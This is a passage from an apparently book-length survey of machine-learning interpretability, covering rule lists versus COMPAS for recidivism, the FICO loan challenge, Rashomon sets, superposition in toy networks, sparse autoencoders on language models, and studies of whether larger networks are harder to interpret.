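The data covered 6,907 people with complete records, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Always predicting no new charge would therefore be right 54% of the time. Over ten rounds, each testing on a different tenth of the data, CORELS averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. That is a difference of three or four people in a test group of 692. The CORELS rules varied slightly between rounds, sometimes with a different age band or a fourth rule. Random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines showed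 no statistically significant improvement over the rules.

None of these results is impressive, since about a third of the predictions are wrong. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports on a study by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants from the same source. They were right about reoffending 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

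A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain a mistake. If 1% of answers contain a typing error and errors are independent, about 75% of questionnaires with 137 answers will have at least one error, compared with 3% for the three facts in the rule list.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it may seem. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. Its opacity comes from secrecy, as with the confidential fraud data. The researchers also trained and tested CORELS on people from the same county, which gave it an advantage over COMPAS.

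The comparison with random forests and boosted trees is a better test of whether complicated logic helps, but it is also limited because those programs received only the 13 yes-or-no inputs, which omit much of the detail about age and record. Nobody in this study trained a flexible model on all 137 answers, so one of the 9,316 pairs of answers could still contain something useful. However, COMPAS is based on those answers and did no better than three rules, which makes it less likely that the answers add much.

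Both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. When Angelino and colleagues included race as an input to CORELS, none of the lists it found used race. But the rules depend on age and recorded crimes, and Black defendants in these data were younger and had 4.4 recorded crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Because the rules are visible, people can argue about whether a court should count prior offences in this way, which is harder to do with a secret formula.

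Angelino and colleagues describe an earlier study that used New York police records to predict whether officers would find a weapon on a person they had stopped. The study started with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, and then kept the three with the largest weights. It rounded those weights to 3, 1 and 1 so that an officer could add them up. Using 325,800 stops, CORELS found lists of about five rules that would recover at least half of the weapons if officers searched well under a quarter of the people. With the three-number score, officers would have to search more than 30% to find a similar share. Both models are tiny, so the difference comes from how the designers looked for a small model. The test didn't include the full 7,705-variable regression, so it doesn't show how much worse either small model performs by comparison.

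### The loan challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO published the loan data and challenged researchers to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their predictions. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues entered a model that needs no separate explanation, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

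The model works like a form with ten sections, called subscales. Each covers between one and four of the 23 inputs, such as those about late payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. Within a section, every input has a table of points. The one for the external risk estimate is:

| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
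| 81 or more | −1.094 |
| Missing, code −7 or −8 | 0 |
| Missing, code −9 | +1.094 |

The points come from a series of overlapping conditions. Training gave 0.782 points for a score below 64, 0.748 for one below 71, 0.595 for one below 76, 0.768 for one below 81, and −1.094 for having a score at all. An applicant with a score of 33 meets every condition and receives

$$0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 - 1.094 = 1.799$$

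The researchers didn't allow any of the first four numbers to be negative, so a worse score can never make an applicant look safer. FICO had asked for this property for several inputs. An applicant with the missing-value code −9 counts as slightly riskier than one with a score of 64 to 70, and anyone who thinks this is unfair can point to the line in the table that sets it.

Each section converts its points into a separate risk. For an applicant in the lowest band of this table, that risk is 81.9%. The model multiplies each of the ten risks by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a final probability. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the sections on late payments and the age of accounts contributed the most, at 1.973 and 1.947. A loan officer could tell the applicant this, and it would describe the actual calculation.

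The model has no separate term for any of the 253 possible pairs of inputs. Inputs in the same section affect one another slightly because of the conversion to a risk, but nobody has to look up a combination. Chen and colleagues found the model as accurate as other common types in tests on five random splits of the data. It also won the competition's recognition award.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a much shorter entry, a model with only two rules of three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, while the best model of any kind reached about 74%, a difference of roughly 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. FICO then showed data scientists the explanations from different entries, without the predictions, and asked them to work out what each model would predict. The two-rule model won first place. This exercise tested simulatability with professionals, and it favoured a very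 small model for the same reason as the apartment experiments did.

The ten-section form uses all 23 inputs and, according to its designers, loses no accuracy, but filling it in by hand would take a while. The two rules fit in a sentence or two but are two percentage points less accurate. Neither case required a network or a large ensemble, despite the mixed inputs.

Chen and colleagues give a reason not to generalise too freely. Each of FICO's inputs already meant something, so the model didn't have to derive useful quantities from raw data. One input, the external risk estimate, is a risk score that somebody else had calculated. Some of the complexity may therefore lie in the method that produced that score, where the applicant can't see it.

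### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

If very different models tie on the same data, there must be many good models to choose from. Researchers call the models of a given type that predict about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines it as

$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon\,\}$$

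Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the models under consideration, $L(h)$ is the loss of model $h$, $h^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\epsilon$ is the extra loss people will accept. The readable models are in $\mathcal{H}$, so the best of them can match the loss of $h^*$ but not beat it. A trade-off arises only if no readable model has a loss within $\epsilon$ of $L(h^*)$.

Whether it does depends on $\epsilon$. FICO's two-rule model is in the set if a lender accepts losing three percentage points of accuracy, but not if the lender accepts losing only one. The mathematics doesn't determine $\epsilon$, so the lender has to judge how much accuracy to give up for a short rule.

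Rudin uses the idea to explain why readable models turn up in so many fields. Limited data are compatible with many models that make different predictions. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is that some simple model comes close to one of them and so belongs to the set too. Rudin suspects this is the case, citing how often different algorithms perform equally well, and adds that a readable model may exist and still be hard to find.

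A large set of similarly accurate models also has a drawback, because the choice between them can determine what happens to an individual. Two models that are each right about 66.5% of defendants could disagree about as many as 67% of them if they never made the same mistake, though in practice their mistakes would overlap far more. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) shows two short rule sets for the Florida data with similar accuracy but very different rates of predicted reoffending by race. Both are readable, but reading one would not reveal that the other exists. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. The variety also means that they shouldn't assume the rules they pick are the causes of reoffending.

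### Why noise favours simple models

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues have developed this into an argument about noise, the part of an outcome that the inputs can't predict. Whether a person faces a new charge within two years depends on chance meetings, police patrols and much else that happens after the record ends, so two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

The argument starts from the effect of noise on measured accuracy. If a model is wrong with probability $e$, its error rate on $N$ test cases has a standard deviation of

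$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{N}}$$

For the rule list, with $e = 0.335$ and 692 test cases, this gives a spread of 0.018, the same as Angelino and colleagues observed between test groups. A model that was wrong only 5% of the time would have a spread of 0.008. Noisy outcomes therefore make it harder to tell whether a model is good or did well by chance.

This affects flexible models most. A program that can choose among very many complicated models will find some that fit chance patterns in the training data, and these do worse on new cases. Engineers notice the drop when they test on data held back from training, and respond by limiting the program to simpler models, such as shallower trees or shorter lists. A larger share of these simpler models tend to perform almost as well as the best one, so an engineer is more likely to find one that is also readable.

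Noise also narrows the gap in another way. Suppose one model predicts some underlying tendency correctly 95% of the time and a simpler one 90% of the time, but chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. The first model will be right in 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%, of cases, and the second in 66%. The difference shrinks from five points to two, and with 692 test cases, chance alone would produce a spread nearly that large.

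How reassuring this is depends on where the noise comes from. If luck decides 30% of outcomes, no model could have done much better, and the simple one loses little accuracy. But if the reversals are errors in the records, the complicated model may be five points better at predicting what people actually do, and the data would not show it. The Florida data record new charges, so they miss people who commit crimes but are never charged.

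The argument also gives reason to expect a simple model but doesn't guarantee one. A "simpler" model may still be a decision tree too large for anyone to follow. And when the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a dog, noise gives no reason to expect a short rule.

### Where opaque models predict better

On some records the readable models lose. Crosato, Liberati and Repetto (2021), in *Look Who's Talking*, predicted which of 105,058 small and medium-sized Italian manufacturers would fail within a year. Only 1,807 did. The inputs were nine figures from the firms' accounts, such as sales, cash flow and profit margin. The results on firms held back from training were:

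| Model | AUROC | Failures caught | Survivors correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.843 | 82.1% | 71.9% |
| Neural network | 0.827 | 69.4% | 82.9% |
| BGEVA, a regression designed for rare events | 0.819 | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.809 | 74.5% | 73.6% |

The test data would have contained about 540 failures. XGBoost would have caught about 40 more of them than logistic regression, with about 530 more false alarms. Whether a bank would accept that tradeoff depends on how much each kind of mistake costs, but XGBoost's higher AUROC means it also ranked the firms better overall.

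These inputs are all numbers, so mixed input types can't explain the gap. Crosato and colleagues' plots of XGBoost suggest another cause. The predicted risk drops sharply when a firm's profit margin goes from negative to positive, and hardly changes after that. A single weight can't represent such a step, but a points table like the one for the loan data can. The study didn't test an additive model with such steps, so some of the gap between 0.809 and 0.843 may come from using a straight line rather than from requiring a readable model.

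However, more flexible curves don't always close the gap. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for its opaque model and 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves, and treats the difference as a real loss. It still defends the compromise that Rudin rejects. A predictor built from the opaque model's explanations came close to the opaque model on the same data, so an engineer could keep the accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown. But the paper concedes that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well on this measure and still be useless to a person.

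*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks. Random forests beat the best readable method, Chipper, which produces short rule lists or similar models, by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUROC. Garouani and colleagues consider this a limited penalty. That is fair for accuracy, but an AUROC gap near the 0.1 limit would be about three times the difference between XGBoost and logistic regression on the Italian firms.

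*GlassMol* (2026) found the reverse on 13 data sets about drug molecules. It makes a network pass its information through a layer of named chemical concepts before predicting, for example, whether a molecule can enter the brain. Adding this layer to a network based on a language model improved results on every data set, raising AUROC by 0.057 on average. Adding it to a network for molecular graphs improved results on nine of the 13 and tied on one. A person can check which concepts led to a prediction, but the network that calculates those concepts remains as hard to follow.

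Across the tabular data, the measured loss in predictive performance from using a readable model ranges from undetectable, on the Florida defendants and the card payments, to a few hundredths of AUROC on the Italian firms. The Florida, FICO and Italian studies are all from 2021 or earlier, and none includes a pretrained network such as TabPFN. Developers train such a network in advance on a very large number of artificial tables, so that it can apply general patterns to a small data set that would otherwise be too noisy for a flexible model. If it can do that for loan files, a tie between logistic regression and boosted trees no longer shows that a readable model predicts as well as the best flexible one.

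## Networks with more learned features than neurons

The points table for FICO's loan data is readable because people had named all 23 inputs before training began. A neural network also computes intermediate quantities, called learned features, that nobody has named. In a language model, one might represent whether a text is in French, and another whether it mentions a dog. If each learned feature had its own neuron, people could label the neurons one at a time. But many networks seem to hold more learned features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. Superposition is a form of dimensionality reduction that the network learns during training, but it doesn't come with a table of loadings showing how much each feature contributes to each neuron.

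### A network that compresses and rebuilds

Superposition is hard to study in a large network because nobody knows what the features are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. The network squeezes a list of $n$ features, $x$, into a smaller number of hidden values, $h$, and then tries to rebuild the list:

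$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The network uses the same weights, $W$, for both steps, and $W^T$ means that it uses them in reverse. Training sets $b$, which is a constant for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance, $I_i$, which determines how much an error in that feature adds to the loss:

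$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

For comparison, the researchers trained a linear version without the ReLU. With 20 features and five hidden values, it kept only the five most important features, however rare the features were. This is much like principal component analysis. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present, but it stored more features as they became rarer.

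The loss of the linear version shows what holds it back. Up to a constant factor, it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ among the hidden values. The first sum falls when the network stores another feature. The second rises when directions overlap, and in a linear network this cost is never worth paying. The ReLU changes the balance because it deletes negative errors. If only one feature is present, a negative overlap with another feature costs nothing.

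### Two features in one number

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two yes-or-no features, each present with probability $p$, share one hidden value, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If $h$ is 1, the first feature is present, and if it is −1, the second is. The network makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel out and $h$ is 0, the same value as when neither is present.

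Both features are present with probability $p^2$, which causes two errors, so the expected loss from sharing is $2p^2$. A network that stores only the first feature is wrong whenever the second is present, so its expected loss is $p$. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the expected loss is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, 50 times as much. Sharing gives a lower expected loss whenever $p$ is below one half.

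A purely linear readout of $h$ recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. Researchers often fit a linear readout to a network's activity to test whether the network represents a feature. Shi and colleagues warn that a low score on this test doesn't mean the feature is absent.

### Five features in a plane

A network with two hidden values represents each feature as an arrow in a plane. Elhage and colleagues gave such a network five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

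In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. The overlap of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The table shows what the network rebuilds if the constants $b$ are zero and every feature present has a value of 1:

| Features present | Before the ReLU, features 1 to 5 | After the ReLU |
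|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is alone, the ReLU removes both large negative overlaps, and only the two values of 0.31 are wrong. Adding a negative constant can remove those too, if the arrows become longer to compensate. But if this correction is strong enough to make a full-strength feature come out at exactly 1 and its neighbours at 0, a half-strength feature comes out at 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used only a slight negative constant.

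No constant can correct the last row. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow in the direction of feature 2, so the two hidden values are exactly the same as if only feature 2 were present, with a value of 0.62.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present 10% of the time, two or more coincide in about 8% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, that falls to 0.1%.

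Training also arranges the overlaps to make errors rarer, whereas collisions in a hash table are random. Elhage and colleagues found that networks placed features that tend to occur together at right angles where there was room, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. If two features always occurred together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum, which is their first principal component. The trained networks mixed superposition, which works best for rare features, with principal components, which work best for correlated ones.

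### Neurons with several meanings

If the first arrow of the pentagon points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's weights for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A reading of 0.31 could mean that feature 2 or feature 5 is present, or that feature 1 is present at about a third of its strength. A person needs to see the other neuron's reading to work out which. Researchers call neurons like this, which have no single meaning, polysemantic.

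Polysemantic neurons can be easy to misread. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would see its main feature and miss the others.

Whether neurons are polysemantic depends on how often features are present in the data. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were present at least half the time. When features were present 5% to 8% of the time, the network represented eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic.

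A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features whose directions are at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found polysemantic neurons in language models but still calls superposition in those models a hypothesis.

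Elhage and colleagues report that adding a penalty on the hidden values to the loss removes superposition from the toy networks, but the networks then rebuild their inputs less accurately. They expect the drop in accuracy to be large for a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because much of the information it stores is very rare. Some of the people it stores information about probably appear less than once per million tokens (words or pieces of words). A network with many more neurons, only a few of them active at a time, might need less superposition for the same amount of computing.

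### Undoing the overlap with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and try to separate its features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the standard form. For activity $h$, the autoencoder calculates a strength $z_i$ for every dictionary entry and rebuilds the activity from the directions $d_i$:

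$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + c) \qquad h' = \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activity. The second penalises the total strength of the entries it uses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the pentagon's two neurons have activations of 0.31 and 0.95, and the autoencoder has already learned the five correct directions. Feature 2 with a strength of 1 reproduces these activations exactly, but so do features 1 and 3 together with a strength of 1.62 each. The total strengths are 1 and 3.24, so the penalty favours feature 2 alone, which is probably the correct explanation if features are rare.

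With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty makes the loss lowest when feature 2 has a strength of 0.95, slightly below its true value. When features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, the penalty also causes the autoencoder to represent the activity as feature 2 at about 0.6, the same mistake that the original network makes.

In practice the autoencoder also has to learn the directions, from many examples of activity. Nobody knows how many directions there are, so the engineer has to choose the size of the dictionary.

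### From 512 neurons to GPT-4 and Claude

Dictionaries of learned features soon grew much larger and took more compute to train. In 2023, Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Even these dictionaries left much unexplained. When OpenAI's researchers replaced the activity in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's version of it, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) reports that the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer of Claude. About two thirds of the 34 million entries never became active. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but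 the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. They thought finding every feature in every layer might take much more computing power than training Claude had taken.

People can't inspect millions of entries by hand, so language models now describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) show a language model 40 short texts that activate an entry and ask what the texts have in common. They estimate that this costs $200 per million entries. Checking the descriptions would cost more, about $6,000 to $7,000 per million entries using the tests they propose and an open model. An older method, which predicts an entry's activity token by token, would cost about $2.2 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

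Their tests also compare autoencoders with raw neurons. In one, a language model reads a description and decides which passages activate the entry. In the other, it sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marks are right. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both. The median scores were:

| What the descriptions are of | Marked words | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
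| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Untrained autoencoder with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The comparison favours the neurons because it counts only the 32 most active ones for each token. In Llama, they still did no better than an untrained autoencoder. The dictionary entries were much easier to describe, especially in the larger of Gemma's two dictionaries. However, the larger dictionary also had more rarely active entries. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of its entries were active at most 200 times, compared with about 10% in the smaller one.

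### Entries that change when training is repeated

A network may not use a dictionary entry even if people can describe it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Explaining 65% of the variance in Claude's activations is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features Claude uses.

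The same researchers trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing either the directions or the activity patterns at random values. Language models could describe the entries of these autoencoders almost as well as those of fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90). The partly random autoencoders also scored close to the fully trained ones on detecting properties of a text (0.69 against 0.72) and about the same on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Paulo and colleagues' random autoencoder did far worse, presumably because none of it was trained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained the parts they didn't fix. A good score may show only that an autoencoder found some pattern in the activity that people can describe.

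Dictionaries also vary between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values share only about 30% of their entries. The hidden neurons in Burrell's digit recogniser also varied between runs, but the variation is more damaging here because the dictionary was supposed to reveal features that belong to the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

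People who already know which property they are looking for may do better without a dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also cites work in which plain logistic regression on a network's activity detected given properties better than autoencoder-based methods did. This held when examples were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. But logistic regression needs labelled examples, so unlike autoencoders, it can't find a property that nobody has thought of. Shi and colleagues conclude that autoencoders have been useful for detecting and changing behaviour in particular settings.

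Testing whether the network uses an entry requires changing that entry and seeing whether the output changes as its description predicts. Even if it does, the description might fail in cases nobody has tried.

### More room and more to store

A larger network learns more features but also has more neurons to represent them. Superposition therefore gets worse with size only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons.

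Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the overlap. If $d$ arrows of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of one arrow with all the others add up, on average, to at least

$$\frac{d}{m} - 1$$

For the pentagon this is 5/2 − 1, or 1.5, and its overlaps match it exactly (0.31² twice plus 0.81² twice). The table applies the formula to larger networks, along with the smallest typical overlap between two features:

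| Dimensions | Features | Overlap of two features | Total squared overlap per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.030 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.009 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 99 |

In all three wider networks, any two features overlap less than in the narrow one. The total overlap per feature can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the number of features. Anyone interpreting a neuron has to account for the total, so smaller overlaps between pairs don't by themselves make a network easier to interpret.

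In toy networks, the effect of width on the number of features stored per dimension depends on how many features are available. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, where features were plentiful, doubling the hidden dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number per dimension stayed the same. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks of increasing width on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 present at a time. Narrow networks stored only some of the features. As width increased, the number stored per dimension rose to a peak and then fell, because there were no new features left to store.

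The peak comes near a critical width, beyond which the network stores every feature. With $n$ features in all and $E$ present at a time, that width grows roughly in proportion to

$$E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

For these networks the formula gives 265, which must still be multiplied by a moderate constant. The result depends far more on how many features are present at once than on how many exist. With a million features instead of 10,000, it would rise only to about 495. Making some features rarer than others raises the critical width, because the network stores the rarest ones last.

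If the number of features to learn is fixed, superposition first gets worse as a model grows, then better. Nobody knows how many features language has, or whether current models have passed the point where superposition is worst.

### What language models show

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured how much directions overlap in the last layer of open language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. This layer has one direction for each token the model can output. The models they describe have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of dimensions, $m$, increased.

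Superposition among tokens therefore decreases as models get wider, because engineers fix the vocabulary and a wider model has more dimensions for the same tokens. This is little evidence about learned features such as "mentions a dog", because their number isn't fixed. Random directions in $m$ dimensions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the trend alone doesn't show that training has arranged the token directions well.

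Liu and colleagues also use superposition to explain why larger models predict text better. If errors come mainly from overlaps, the loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$, down to a floor set by the unpredictability of language. They fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

and found that $\alpha$ was 0.91, with a margin of 0.04, close to the 1 that their toy model predicts. At that rate, doubling the width removes nearly half of the avoidable loss. The match supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a language model also makes errors in processing its features, and the researchers could not measure those separately.

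Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. In their toy networks, a common training setting called weight decay controls how much superposition develops, so it is partly an engineering choice. If they are right, designers have a reason to encourage superposition to improve predictions, even though it makes the neurons harder to read.

A model's width also grows more slowly than its number of weights. In the Chinchilla family of language models, the number of weights grows roughly as the width to the power of 2.5, so a model with ten times as many weights is only about 2.5 times as wide. If the number of learned features in a layer grew as fast as the weights, that model would have about four times as many features per dimension. Liu and colleagues add that models above 70 billion weights seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, which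 does not add dimensions to any one layer.

Dictionary sizes don't show how fast the actual number of features grows. The increase from 131,072 entries to 34 million reflects engineers' choices and budgets, and many of the entries never became active or would probably change if the dictionary were trained again.

### Counting features by how much they are used

Bereska and colleagues propose a measure that depends less on the size of the dictionary. They calculate each entry's share, $p_i$, of the total activity, and then the effective number of features:

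$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

If four entries are equally active, $F$ is 4. If one entry accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A value of 2 means the layer works like one with twice as many neurons and no overlap, so superposition is a form of lossy compression.

In toy networks where researchers knew the true value, the measure of superposition had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition was highest in the early layers and then declined, so a single figure for a whole model can be misleading. The measure relies on an autoencoder, so it has the autoencoder's weaknesses when the true features are unknown.

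Bereska and colleagues tested whether superposition is linked to a network's robustness against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network fail. Because features in superposition overlap, small changes to several unimportant features can add up to a false reading of an important one. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. This suggests that adversarial training, which includes such examples, should reduce superposition.

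In toy networks, adversarial training reduces superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, because the networks store fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave networks with 20 hidden dimensions 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, whereas networks with ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities.

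Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training of image classifiers reduced the effective number of features when the task was complex or the network was small. But when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, it increased the number, and the network still became more robust. A network therefore doesn't necessarily use extra capacity to separate the features it already has.

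## Neurons and circuits compared in small and large networks

Researchers can also test whether larger networks are harder to interpret, without knowing how many features they contain. The comparison is simplest for image networks, because people can judge by eye what activates a neuron.

### Guessing which picture activates a neuron

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine image networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 neurons at random from each network. For each neuron, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then said which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each neuron, and 76,000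 answers passed the quality checks.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, although the networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. The newest designs scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network, but most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that greater size didn't make networks easier to interpret, but only weak evidence that it made them harder to interpret.

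The 80% score also makes the neurons look easier to understand than they are. In the main test, one new image was among those that activated the neuron most in the whole collection, and the other was among those that activated it least. When the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images on two networks, scores fell sharply. With computer-generated examples instead of photographs, scores fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a neuron most, but not how it responds to other images. The same problem arose in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

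A larger network has more neurons to interpret, even if neurons are equally readable at every network size. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

### Heatmaps that miss the disease

For people who only want to know which part of an image led to a decision, explanation methods produce a heatmap that rates every pixel. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five such methods to eleven networks with 6.9 million to 302.8 million weights. The images were chest X-rays and photographs of pets in which people had marked the diseased area or the animal.

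One of their two scores works as follows. If an expert has marked 1,000 pixels, the program takes the 1,000 pixels that the heatmap rates highest and counts what share of them lie inside the marked area. A random heatmap would therefore score about the same as the marked share of the image:

| Images | Marked share of the image | Scores across all networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
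| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 |

The researchers ran 90 statistical tests of whether size made a difference within a family of networks. They found no significant difference in 48 of them. The largest network did best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were tiny.

These results are evidence against the idea that larger networks give better explanations, but they are of little use for judging whether larger networks are harder to read. Many of the heatmaps were barely better than random, so their quality could not vary much with network size. A low score is also ambiguous. Networks detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but their heatmaps almost entirely missed the marked areas. Either the heatmaps were wrong about what the networks used, or the networks relied on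 something outside the damaged part of the lung.

Some evidence suggests that size makes this kind of explanation worse in language models. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights puzzles in which one example settles the rule. For instance, changing "aa" to "aaaa" and "hh" to "hhhh" could mean either adding two letters or doubling them, but changing "vvv" to "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. They then checked whether explanation methods identified the decisive example.

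Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, generally did worse on larger models. Removing one example at a time and watching the output worked best overall. Asking the model which example had been decisive worked better on larger models. The researchers could check those answers because they had built the puzzles, but such a check isn't possible with most real questions.

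### Neuron descriptions written by GPT-4

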